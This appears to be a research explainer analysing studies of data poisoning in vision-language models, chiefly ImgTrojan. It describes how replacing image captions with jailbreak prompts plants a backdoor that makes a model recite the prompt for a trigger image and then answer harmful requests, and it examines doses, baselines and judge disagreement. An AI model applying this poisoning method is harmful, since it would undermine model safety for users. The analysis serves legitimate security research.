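# How many poisoned image–caption pairs make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests

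## What is a poisoned image–caption pair, and how is the dose measured?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train such models on large collections of images paired with captions or with questions and answers. Much of that material comes from the public web, so an attacker can plant altered examples in it, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned pair is an image and a text, at least one of which the attacker has altered or added. The attacks that matter most for safety aim at unsafe compliance, meaning that the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have reported success with anything from one image in about ten thousand to a few hundred pairs. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the model learns from a caption and what total each percentage is measured against.

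### Architecture and training

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them with the user's request to generate an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, connected the image encoder from CLIP (an OpenAI model that matches images with captions) to the chat model Vicuna with a single matrix. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, with a two-layer network as the connector.

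LLaVA was trained in two stages. The first trained only the connecting network, in one pass through 595,000 image–caption pairs. Each caption was used as the answer to a randomly chosen request to describe the image. The second stage, which is what "visual instruction tuning" usually refers to, trained both the connecting network and the language model, in three passes through 158,000 examples. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, used a second-stage mixture of 665,000 examples, which *ViCA* (2026) reuses.

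*Byte Language Models* (2026) still follows the LLaVA recipe, with a frozen encoder and one pass per stage. But Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe updating all parameters during instruction tuning as the general practice, and both Qwen3-VL and the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) are trained with everything unfrozen once the connecting network is in place. So a poisoned pair can alter more of a typical 2026 model than it could of LLaVA. This seems to matter little at high doses. When *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, poisoned 5% of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data, the model gave harmful answers to 97.1% of requests with the encoder frozen and 99.7% with every part trainable.

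### What one altered caption does

Write $I_i$ for the image in example $i$, $x_i$ for the instruction, $y_i$ for the recorded response and $\Psi$ for the model's parameters. Over $N$ examples, tuning looks for the trainable parameters that minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Psi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{\Psi}(y_i \mid x_i, I_i)$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. Only the response's tokens count towards the loss.

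The formula has no term for whether a response is true, relevant or safe. If a photograph is captioned "a dog asleep on a rug", training makes that caption more probable given the photograph and a request to describe it. If an attacker has replaced the caption with other text, training makes that text more probable in the same way. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) replaced captions with jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to talk a chat model out of its refusals. The model then learned to produce such a prompt as its description of a harmless picture. *BackdoorVLM* gives clean and poisoned examples separate loss terms, but the two terms carry equal weight when the attacker can change only the data, so each poisoned example counts no more than a clean one.

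It is natural to measure the dose as a percentage because of the $1/N$ in the formula. If $M$ of the $N$ examples are poisoned, they supply a share $M/N$ of the terms in the average. But training takes thousands of small steps, each on a small batch rather than the whole average, and a poisoned pair changes the parameters in every batch that contains it, however many clean batches come in between. The formula doesn't show whether the clean batches undo those changes, and most of the disagreement about whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters is over that question.

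### Refusals and the attacker

Refusals mostly come from the language model, which its developers usually train to decline harmful requests before anyone attaches an image encoder. Visual instruction tuning then undoes some of that training, even without an attacker. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent identical text-only requests to Vicuna and to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model built on it. Vicuna failed to refuse 3.28% of the harmful instructions in the AdvBench test set, compared with 6.45% for LLaVA-1.5. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, the rate rose from 9.5% for Vicuna to 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5.

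Unsafe examples in LLaVA's training set caused some of this increase. Zong and colleagues retrained the model without the 247 examples that an automatic classifier had flagged as unsafe, but the two rates fell only to 5.77% and 22.5%, which reversed about a fifth to a quarter of the increase. In the 13-billion-parameter version, removing these examples reversed most of the increase on XSTest but again little of it on AdvBench. Ordinary, harmless image data can apparently make a model refuse less often on its own.

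Even without poisoning, refusals can also depend on the form of answer requested. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models harmful requests in two matched versions, one asking for a written answer and the other for a point or box on the image. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower when the request was for a point or box, depending on the kind of harm.

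All of that is general loss of safety, which anyone can find by testing the model with harmful requests. A backdoor produces the planted behaviour only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a pattern laid over an image, or one particular image. The usual safety tests may miss a backdoor because none of their inputs contains the trigger.

The attacker in these experiments is fairly weak. *BackdoorVLM* distinguishes attackers who control the training process from those who can only add examples to the data, and the second kind is relevant to poisoned captions. These attackers can upload pairs to the web or to a shared dataset, choosing both the picture and the text, but they can't set the learning rate or the number of passes, or decide which parts of the model stay frozen. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that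 the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture. To use a backdoor later, the attacker must be able to send the trigger to the finished model, which is easy with a public chatbot.

An attacker chooses how many poisoned pairs to plant, but the amount of clean data the developer uses determines what fraction of the dataset is poisoned. Training on more clean data gives developers some protection if the attack's success depends on that fraction, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned pairs.

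### Counting the poison

Three measures of dose are easy to confuse. The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned examples in the training set. The poison fraction is that count divided by the total number of training examples. Exposures are the total number of times training processes a poisoned example. If no examples are deliberately repeated, exposures equal the poison count times the number of passes through the data.

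Suppose an attacker gets 100 poisoned pairs into a training set of 10,000, and then the same 100 into a set of 1,000,000:

| | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 100 | 100 |
| Poison fraction | 1% | 0.01% |
| Exposures after one pass | 100 | 100 |
| Exposures after three passes | 300 | 300 |
| Poisoned pairs per batch of 128, on average | 1.28 | 0.0128 |

In the small set, a typical batch contains one or two poisoned pairs. In the large set, only about one batch in 78 contains any. To keep the fraction at 1%, an attacker would have to plant 10,000 pairs in the large set, compared with 100 in the small one. In LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training examples, 100 poisoned pairs would be 0.015%.

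Published doses need checking against the raw counts. Tao and colleagues label 92 poisoned images among 9,198 as "0.01%", but the true figure is 1%. The unit can also vary. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the 25 poisoned samples amount to 125 image–text pairs, and the stated rate of 0.08% refers to the pairs.

### Attack success rate and its controls

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. For unsafe compliance, that is the share of harmful requests the model answers. The judge of what counts as an answer may be a person, another model or a simple rule. Zong and colleagues' headline figures count every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a looser test than checking whether the response is harmful.

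A success rate measured with the trigger present means little without the poisoned model's rate when the trigger is absent and the original model's rate. *BackdoorVLM* poisoned about 1% of the data and used a small patch on the image as the trigger. The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 complied with 32.3% of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1% without it, while the original model, before any of this tuning, complied with 35.6%. The patch added about six points, but the poisoned model was, if anything, a little safer than the original.

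So two controls are needed. The no-trigger control runs the poisoned model on the same requests without the trigger, to distinguish a backdoor from a general loss of safety. The unpoisoned control runs those requests on a model trained without the poisoned pairs, which shows what the model would have done anyway. The best estimate of the backdoor's effect is the difference in compliance with and without the trigger in the poisoned model, minus the same difference in the unpoisoned one.

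An attack's measured strength depends on which unpoisoned model is the baseline. Tao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 as released answered 21.6% of their harmful requests, while a copy tuned on their captions with no poison answered 8.8%. Any attack therefore looks 12.8 percentage points stronger when compared with the tuned copy. The tuned copy is still the right baseline, because it differs from the poisoned model only in the poison. *BackdoorVLM* uses the original model as its clean reference, so its comparisons mix the effect of poisoning with the effect of further tuning.

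The no-trigger control should also include an image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank canvas to requests without changing the text. On three of four commercially hosted models, refusals of borderline but harmless questions rose by 23 to 51 points. On harmful requests, the canvas lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points. Some open models showed no such effect and two showed the reverse, and the results also varied with the canvas's colour and size. Comparing a trigger image with no image therefore mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of having any picture, and the error could go in either direction. An ordinary picture of similar size is a much better comparison.

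### Three pairs in three million

Concern about tiny doses of poisoned image–caption data goes back to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP-style models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors and can then classify an image by finding the label with the closest vector. These models don't write answers and have no refusals to remove, so the attack succeeded when the model misclassified an image. It also worked by corrupting the image encoder, which LLaVA's recipe keeps frozen. The paper is therefore a precedent for small doses, but only indirect evidence about compliance with harmful requests.

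The easier of their two attacks made the model misclassify one chosen image as one chosen label out of a thousand. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset worked 40% of the time across 32 trained models. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 pairs worked 20% of the time. Both doses are 0.0001% of the dataset. Five times as many pairs at the same fraction did worse, which is slightly awkward for any simple rule, but the two datasets differ in more than size, and results from 32 models can vary a lot by chance.

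A backdoor took more poisoned pairs. To make any image with a small patch fall into the attacker's class, Carlini and Terzis used 300 pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, and reached 50% success. Their text gives the lowest backdoor dose as 0.0005%, which would be 15 images, but this appears to be a slip because the plotted results begin at 150, or 0.005%. Training also ran for 30 passes, far more than the one to three usual in the LLaVA recipe, so the three-pair attack had 90 exposures and the 300-pair backdoor had 9,000.

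Later papers report these numbers with varying precision. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) correctly cites the figure of 3 in 3 million. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the dose as less than 0.1%, which is true, but that limit is ten times the backdoor figure and a thousand times the single-image figure. Yang and colleagues extended the idea to image search, where 125 poisoned pairs put a chosen picture of an aeroplane among the top five results for 92.8% of test captions about sheep, compared with 3.2% for randomly chosen captions.

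In an early test, Carlini and Terzis also found that, for this kind of model, diluting a fixed number of poisoned pairs in a larger dataset had little effect until the poisoned fraction was very small. They grew the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million examples and trained eight models at each size. To save computing time, they measured how similar the encoder's vectors became for different images carrying the patch, instead of the attack's success rate. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect stayed about the same as the fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it held up to one million examples, then weakened at two and three million.

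## What happened when 1 to 92 captions were poisoned?

Tao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong posted *ImgTrojan* in March 2024 and published a revised version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. *ImgTrojan* appears to be the first study to plant different numbers of altered captions in a vision-language model's tuning data and measure how often the model then answered harmful requests.

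A month earlier, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had poisoned LLaVA-1.5 in *Shadowcast* to make it give false descriptions, such as naming the wrong politician or calling junk food healthy. They reported success with as few as 50 altered pairs alongside 3,500 clean ones. Their attack targeted users asking innocent questions, so its success rates don't measure whether a poisoned model refuses harmful requests.

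### How the experiment worked

Tao and colleagues used a public collection of about 10,000 images with detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. They trained on 9,198 image–description pairs and kept 1,023 for testing. The descriptions average 230 tokens, which is long for captions.

The researchers then chose two jailbreak prompts already circulating online, one based on role reversal and the other on a fictional character. Both worked when typed into an unpoisoned model as ordinary text. The researchers picked training images at random and replaced each image's caption with one of these prompts.

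Tao and colleagues tuned a separate model for each combination of prompt and dose, each on its own training set. This gave eight poisoned models, and they tuned a ninth on the unpoisoned captions. All nine began as the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. (They also tried single doses on two other models.) They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA takes much less compute than full tuning, but they list it as a limitation because a fully tuned model might respond differently to the same poison.

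At test time, the model received one of the poisoned training images with a request to describe it. If the attack had worked, the model responded with the jailbreak prompt instead of a description. The harmful request came in the next turn, when the jailbreak prompt was already in the conversation even though the user had never typed it.

The trigger was one exact picture, so the model only had to memorise which text went with it, rather than recognise a patch or a type of scene in new pictures. This makes the attack much more like Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single chosen image, which took three pairs, than their patch backdoor, which took hundreds.

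The models answered harmful requests far more often when they were first asked to describe the picture. With 92 poisoned images, the role-reversal model answered 83.5% of harmful requests after describing the picture, but only 20.3% when the request came with the picture. For the fictional-character model, the rates were 28.1% and 0.4%. Most of the unsafe compliance therefore seems to come from the model reciting a jailbreak prompt in its description and then following it.

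Tao and colleagues collected the harmful requests from public sources and kept a request only if at least one baseline attack had made an unpoisoned model answer it. This filter probably raised every rate in the study, including the baselines. The rates can be compared with each other but not with rates on a standard set such as AdvBench. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the responses using a written guideline, and its labels agreed with human labels on 91% of a random sample.

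### The doses and their true percentages

The main results are below. The third column gives the percentages in the published paper's dataset table, which are wrong.

| Poisoned images | True share of 9,198 | Published percentage | Success, role-reversal prompt | Success, fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| 9 | 0.098% | 0.001% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
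| 5 | 0.054% | 0.0005% | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.0001% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 (tuned on clean captions) | 0% | – | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 0 (original model) | 0% | – | 21.6% | 21.6% |

The published percentages are all too small by a factor of 100. Someone seems to have put a percent sign after the fraction 0.01. The March 2024 version has the correct percentages, so the mistake came in with the revision. The published results table correctly gives the same numbers as plain fractions, without percent signs.

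Poisoning a single image, or one in ten thousand, gave 60.0%, and poisoning one in a hundred gave 83.5%. The dataset table understates both proportions of poisoned images by a factor of 100, implying that they were one in a million and one in ten thousand.

In the March 2024 version, Tao and colleagues describe pairing every image with four slightly different requests for a description, so each image appeared four times in every pass through the data. One poisoned image therefore meant four exposures per pass, nine meant 36, and 92 meant 368. Clean images were repeated just as often, so the repetition didn't change the poison fraction.

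Xu and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5's official LoRA settings as one pass through the data in batches of 128. If Tao and colleagues used those settings, training took about 287 batches, and the single poisoned image appeared in at most four of them, which is surprisingly few for the model to memorise a prompt well enough to reproduce it.

### Where the "51.2% absolute increase" comes from

Tao and colleagues say in their introduction that poisoning one image among 10,000 produces a "51.2% absolute increase" in attack success rate. This is the single-image result for the role-reversal prompt minus the rate for the model tuned on clean captions:

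$$60.0 - 8.8 = 51.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The headline figure is the better of two results. The same subtraction for the fictional-character prompt gives −8.8, because the model poisoned with one image answered none of the requests.

The gain over the original LLaVA-1.5 is only 38.4 points. This is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between the original model and the poisoned copy, but the clean-tuned model is the better baseline for measuring the poison's effect.

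The March 2024 version uses both baselines, so its margins for 92 images (83.5 minus 21.6, or 61.9 points) and for one image (51.2 points) are not directly comparable. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that 91 more poisoned images added about 11 points, but the actual difference is 23.5.

Tuning on clean captions lowered unsafe compliance from 21.6% to 8.8%, which is a little odd because Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA's own instruction tuning raised it. A model tuned only on image descriptions may get worse at following other instructions, including harmful ones, and the judge may label its useless answers as safe. If so, part of the drop comes from lost ability rather than added caution.

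### A flat curve and an almost empty one

For the role-reversal prompt, the success rate barely changed between one poisoned image and nine. The rates were 60.0%, 62.5% and 61.4%, so they did not rise steadily with the dose. With only one model trained per dose, differences that small could easily be chance. Going from nine images to 92 added 22.1 points, but a second automatic judge did not reproduce that rise.

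Planting one image produced a gain of 51.2 points over the clean-tuned model, about two thirds of the largest gain (74.7 points). The experiment therefore never tested a dose low enough for the role-reversal prompt to fail. Since one image is the minimum an attacker can plant, testing a lower fraction would have required adding clean data.

The flat results make some sense if the attack works by memorising individual pictures. Each poisoned image appeared four times in each training pass, whether there was one or 92. Adding more poisoned images gave the attacker more pictures that worked as triggers and gave the model more training on producing the prompt, but it didn't increase the model's exposure to the picture used in a given test. If this explanation is right, an attacker who needs only one working picture has little reason to plant nine.

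The fictional-character prompt gave a very different curve. At one, five and nine poisoned images, its success rates were all below the clean-tuned model's 8.8%, so there is no sign that the poison had an effect. At 92 images, the rate reached 28.1%, which is 19.3 points above the clean-tuned model but only 6.5 points above the original LLaVA-1.5. If there is a minimum number of poisoned images for this prompt in this set-up, it is between 10 and 92.

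The order was reversed when the prompts were typed into the original model as ordinary text: the fictional-character prompt succeeded 69.2% of the time and the role-reversal prompt 48.6%. Tao and colleagues treat these rates as upper bounds for their attack, reasoning that a picture can at best make the model recite the prompt perfectly. But a single poisoned image with the role-reversal prompt exceeded its supposed bound by 11 points, while the fictional-character prompt always stayed well below its own.

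A further test on the 92-image models helps to explain this. Tao and colleagues typed each prompt into each poisoned model as ordinary text:

| Model | Role-reversal prompt, typed | Fictional-character prompt, typed |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6% | 69.2% |
| Poisoned with the role-reversal prompt | 81.2% | 12.2% |
| Poisoned with the fictional-character prompt | 14.0% | 22.4% |

In the model poisoned with the fictional-character prompt, typing that prompt worked 22.4% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the poisoned picture. For the role-reversal prompt, typing worked 81.2% of the time and the picture 83.5%. Because the picture did slightly better than the typed prompt in both cases, poor recall of the text is unlikely to explain the fictional-character attack's low success rate. The tuned model had become much less likely to comply with that prompt, whether it was typed or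 recalled from the picture.

Tuning on captions seems to have weakened both prompts, and the poison then strengthened only the role-reversal one. Each prompt succeeded rarely in the model poisoned with the other (12.2% and 14.0% of the time). Tao and colleagues describe such mismatched attacks as staying at their unpoisoned levels. That is roughly true compared with the clean-tuned model's 8.8% on plain requests, but the same typed prompts had succeeded 69.2% and 48.6% of the time in the original model.

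### The same dose with different layers trained

The result for a given dose also depends on which parts of the model the developer trains. Tao and colleagues repeated the 92-image attack while allowing only one part of the model to change:

| Part trained | Role-reversal prompt | Fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting network and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| Connecting network only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
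| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

Training only the connecting network left the fictional-character prompt at 8.8%, the same as with no poison, and brought the role-reversal prompt to only 22.3%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the link between picture and prompt forms mainly in the language model. This fits how the attack works, since it relies on the language model to reproduce a long memorized text.

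With the same 92 captions, the fictional-character prompt went from 28.1% to 62.7% when training changed only four middle layers. A weak result at some dose is therefore poor evidence that the dose is safe, because another developer could train on the same data differently and get a much less safe model. Tao and colleagues ran this comparison only at 92 images, so the fictional-character prompt might also have worked at one or nine images with only the middle layers trained.

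### Normal ability

A poisoned model is more dangerous if it passes the developer's ordinary tests. Tao and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, the models described images whose captions had not been altered, and two standard scores, BLEU and CIDEr, measured how closely the wording matched the reference descriptions. (CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words.) In the second, the models answered 1,000 questions about pictures from the VQAv2 benchmark.

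| Model | BLEU | CIDEr | VQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 1.87 | 4.59 | 48.3 |
| Tuned on clean captions | 6.81 | 6.91 | 43.9 |
| Role-reversal, 92 images | 6.77 | 7.13 | 44.6 |
| Role-reversal, 9 images | 6.58 | 7.61 | 44.0 |
| Role-reversal, 5 images | 6.47 | 6.12 | 44.8 |
| Role-reversal, 1 image | 6.64 | 7.72 | 44.4 |
| Fictional-character, 92 images | 6.47 | 5.67 | 45.4 |
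| Fictional-character, 9 images | 6.55 | 5.47 | 45.3 |
| Fictional-character, 5 images | 6.38 | 5.86 | 45.8 |
| Fictional-character, 1 image | 6.57 | 7.02 | 45.1 |

Tuning on captions lowered the model's VQAv2 score by about four points. All eight poisoned models scored slightly higher on VQAv2 than the clean-tuned one. Their BLEU scores were less than half a point below the clean-tuned model's and more than three times the original model's.

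The CIDEr scores are less consistent. The three lowest among the tuned models all belong to the fictional-character prompt, so that prompt may have done a little damage. But the role-reversal scores also vary, from 7.61 at nine images to 6.12 at five and 7.72 at one, so the low scores could well be noise. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect any of the eight models. Neither test measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests when it sees an ordinary picture.

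### One size of training set

Every model in the study trained on the same 9,198 images, so the number and fraction of poisoned images always rose and fell together. The single-image result is therefore equally consistent with one image being enough and with 0.01% of the dataset being enough. In LLaVA-1.5's mixture of 665,000 examples, an attacker would still need only one image if the number is what matters, but about 72 if the fraction is.

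In the published introduction, Tao and colleagues write that poisoning one to 100 images in "large-scale datasets" can jailbreak a model, and they mention that LLaVA-1.5 was trained on more than a million image–text pairs. Their own dataset was less than a hundredth of that size, and they list its small scale as a limitation. An experiment must vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately to tell the two rules apart, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) did with text-only models.

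## Does one poisoned image really disable safety?

One altered caption among 9,198 changed how LLaVA-1.5 answered harmful requests. But the appendices to *ImgTrojan* suggest that the change was much narrower than a general loss of safety, and that the 60.0% success rate probably comes from five answers.

### What the model memorised

The poisoned examples only taught the model to recite a jailbreak prompt when asked to describe a particular picture. None of them contained a harmful request or answer.

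The recited prompt affects the next answer because a chat model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. According to Tao and colleagues, the attack's success depends on how well the prompt works as plain text on that model and question, and on how accurately the model recites it when shown the picture.

Write $r$ for the chance that the model recites the prompt when it sees the picture. Write $c$ for its rate of compliance with harmful requests when the prompt is in the conversation, and $b$ for the rate when it isn't. Then, roughly,

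$$\text{attack success rate} \approx r\,c + (1-r)\,b$$

Poisoning could raise any of the three. Disabling safety in the ordinary sense would mean raising $b$, which applies to everyone who uses the model without the poisoned image. If only $r$ goes up, the model is as safe as before for those users.

The one-turn test, which sends the picture and the harmful request together, gives only a rough estimate of $b$ because the poisoned picture is still present. With 92 poisoned images, the role-reversal model's gain over the clean-tuned model falls from 74.7 points to about 11.5 in this test (20.3% against 8.8%). The fictional-character model's one-turn rate was close to zero, so the poisoning had not made it comply with every request.

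The experiment that trained only the middle four layers of the language model gives even stronger evidence for memorisation. With the role-reversal prompt, the model answered 65.2% of harmful requests when it described the picture first (two turns), but only 5.4% when the request came with the picture (one turn). With the fictional-character prompt, the rates were 62.7% and 5.1%. Both one-turn rates are below the clean-tuned model's 8.8%.

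Training only the connecting network gave a one-turn rate of 1.2% for the role-reversal prompt. But training the last four layers gave one-turn rates of 17.1% and 15.6%, so some kinds of tuning may also raise $b$ a little.

A stricter test would have had the same models describe an ordinary picture before receiving the harmful request. A harmless first turn might by itself make a refusal less likely, and comparing one turn with two can't separate that effect from the effect of the recited prompt.

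### A second judge

Because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, Tao and colleagues also scored the main experiments with Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta:

| Poisoned images | Role-reversal, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Role-reversal, Llama Guard 3 | Fictional-character, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fictional-character, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
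| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the role-reversal trend goes the other way, and the rate rises from 44.6% to 80.0% as the number of poisoned images falls from 92 to one. The two judges give roughly similar results for the fictional-character prompt.

The two judges' results also differ for the original model with no jailbreak prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 21.6% of the model's answers harmful, and Llama Guard 3 labelled 0.9%. The single-image model's rate is therefore 38.4 points above the original's according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 79.1 points above it according to Llama Guard 3. Neither judge is consistently stricter, though. When the researchers typed the role-reversal prompt into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard 3 labelled 97.4% of the answers harmful, compared with 85.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

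Tao and colleagues describe the two judges as fairly consistent and report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 across the doses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But at 92 images the judges' rates differ by 38.9 points. If both labelled the same answers, they disagreed about at least 38.9% of them, and at least one judge must be wrong about 19% or more. The appendix gives 91% agreement with human labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo in one place and apparently for Llama Guard 3 in another, but the two figures can't both be true of this model's answers.

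Such disagreement is common. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against multi-turn jailbreaks, compared how several judge models rated individual answers. The ratings from every pair of judges were positively but only moderately correlated, and the study warns against treating the success rate from any single judge as ground truth.

More test questions wouldn't fix this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a judge is an imperfect measure of real success, and that a larger sample reduces chance error but not the judge's systematic errors. Those errors may also change with the dose. For example, a model trained on 92 copies of a role-reversal prompt might give answers that sound harmful but contain little useful information, and two judges could easily label such answers differently. Reading a sample of the 92-image answers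 would show whether this happened.

### Probably five answers

Tao and colleagues don't report error bars or how many answers each rate is based on, but the percentages are consistent with five answers per poisoned image. Llama Guard 3's rates for the role-reversal prompt would then be 27 of 45 answers at nine images, 17 of 25 at five and 4 of 5 at one. Its 4.0% for the fictional-character prompt at five images would be 1 of 25.

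GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates fit the same design if it sometimes failed to return a usable label. Its 61.4% would then be 27 of 44, and its 62.5% would be 15 of 24. Ten answers per image would also fit Llama Guard 3's rates, but only if all its counts at these doses happened to be even.

The headline 60.0% is probably 3 harmful answers out of 5, and Llama Guard 3's 80.0% is probably 4 out of 5. The 20-point gap between the judges would then be a difference of one answer.

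With three harmful answers out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. A model that complied 8.8% of the time, like the clean-tuned one, would give three or more harmful answers out of five in only about 0.6% of tests. At the original model's rate of 21.6%, the chance is about 7%. With Llama Guard 3's labels, the result is much harder to attribute to chance, because a model with the original's 0.9% rate would almost never give four harmful answers out of five. The single image very likely had an effect, but five answers are far too few to justify a figure as precise as 51.2 points.

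The failures need the same caution. The fictional-character prompt's 0.0% at one image would be 0 of 5, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 52%. At nine images it would be 0 of 45, which lowers the upper limit to about 8%. Only the nine-image result is therefore good evidence that the prompt failed in the model tested.

The models trained with five and nine poisoned images give the single-image claim some indirect support. Each of their poisoned pictures appeared as often during training as the lone picture did, so each is nearly another trial of memorising one picture. For the role-reversal prompt, pooling the results for one, five and nine images gives a success rate of about 62% by GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments and 64% by Llama Guard 3's, from 15 pictures and roughly 75 answers. The two judges' scores are close here, and they differ on the shape of the curve almost entirely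 because of the 92-image model. The trials aren't quite equivalent, because the model with nine poisoned pictures trains on the same jailbreak text nine times as often as the single-image model, which probably makes the text easier to learn.

Each dose also had only one training run per prompt. More answers from the same model would give a better estimate of that model's compliance, but they wouldn't show how often a new run with a different picture would succeed. If the single-image attack worked in only 40% of runs, like Carlini and Terzis's three-pair attack, one run would still have a 40% chance of making it look like a success.

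Tao and colleagues filtered the test requests using baseline attacks, one of which was typing the two jailbreak prompts, so the filter raises $c$ in the formula as well as $b$. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the attack would work on 60% of harmful requests in general.

### A larger LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat

Tao and colleagues tried the attack on two other models, at one dose each. They used nine poisoned images with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and their highest dose, 1% of the training images, with Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They didn't test a single poisoned image on either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels give these rates for the 13B model, and the Qwen rates are the ones in the main results for that model:

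| Model and prompt | Two turns | One turn | Original model, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, role-reversal | 27.3% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, fictional-character | 22.2% | 21.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, role-reversal | 23.1% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, fictional-character | 30.1% | 12.4% | 11.3% |

Nine images with the role-reversal prompt succeeded less than half as often in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA as in the 7-billion-parameter version, where the success rate was 61.4%. Yet the prompt worked better on the larger model when typed directly into the original models, succeeding 85.7% of the time on the 13B and 48.6% on the 7B. Either the tuned 13B model rarely recited the prompt when it saw the picture, or tuning made it less willing to follow the prompt once recited. Judged by Llama Guard 3, the attack's success rate on the tuned 13B model was even lower,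 at 8.9%, though Llama Guard 3 flagged no harmful answers from the original 13B model on plain requests.

The fictional-character result is harder to reconcile with the memorisation account. The rate was 22.2% in two turns and 21.4% in one, so the description step added almost nothing. The picture might have acted directly on the model's willingness to answer, or tuning might have made the model more compliant with any picture. A 13B model tuned on clean data would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison uses only the original model. That baseline is also somewhat uncertain, since the March 2024 version of the paper gives it as 5.7%.

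Tao and colleagues conclude that a prompt's performance varies between models, and that success rates seem more stable in the larger LLaVA. The first conclusion is well supported, because one prompt's success rate fell from 61.4% in the smaller model to 27.3% in the larger one, while the other's rose from 0.0% to 22.2%. The second conclusion has limited evidence, since it is based on two prompts at a single dose.

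To separate the picture's effect from the prompt's strength, the researchers tested Qwen-VL-Chat on a different set of harmful requests for each prompt, keeping only those the model answered every time when they typed that prompt. Even on these favourable requests, the picture worked less than a third of the time with about 1% of the data poisoned. The success rate rose by 18.8 percentage points over the original model for the fictional-character prompt and by 11.8 for the role-reversal prompt.

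The 30.1% and 23.1% rates can't be used to judge which prompt was better, because they come from different question sets. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only when they estimate comparable quantities. Comparing one-turn and two-turn rates for each prompt is more informative. With both prompts, the one-turn rate stayed close to the original model's 11.3% and the two-turn rate rose well above it, the same pattern as in the smaller LLaVA.

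Tao and colleagues hypothesize that the weaker result comes from the way Qwen-VL-Chat formats a conversation. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, which may help the model distinguish a jailbreak prompt from the user from one in its own earlier reply. It could then obey the first and ignore the second. One could easily test this without any poisoning by manually inserting the jailbreak prompt into the original model's side of the conversation and seeing whether it complies. They also note that Qwen-VL-Chat has had safety training based on human feedback, which could account for some of the difference.

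The March 2024 version lists the choice of models as a limitation, attributes it to a shortage of computing power, and notes that other architectures may be more or less vulnerable. Both model families tested date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about a vision-language model released in 2026.

### How much safety was lost

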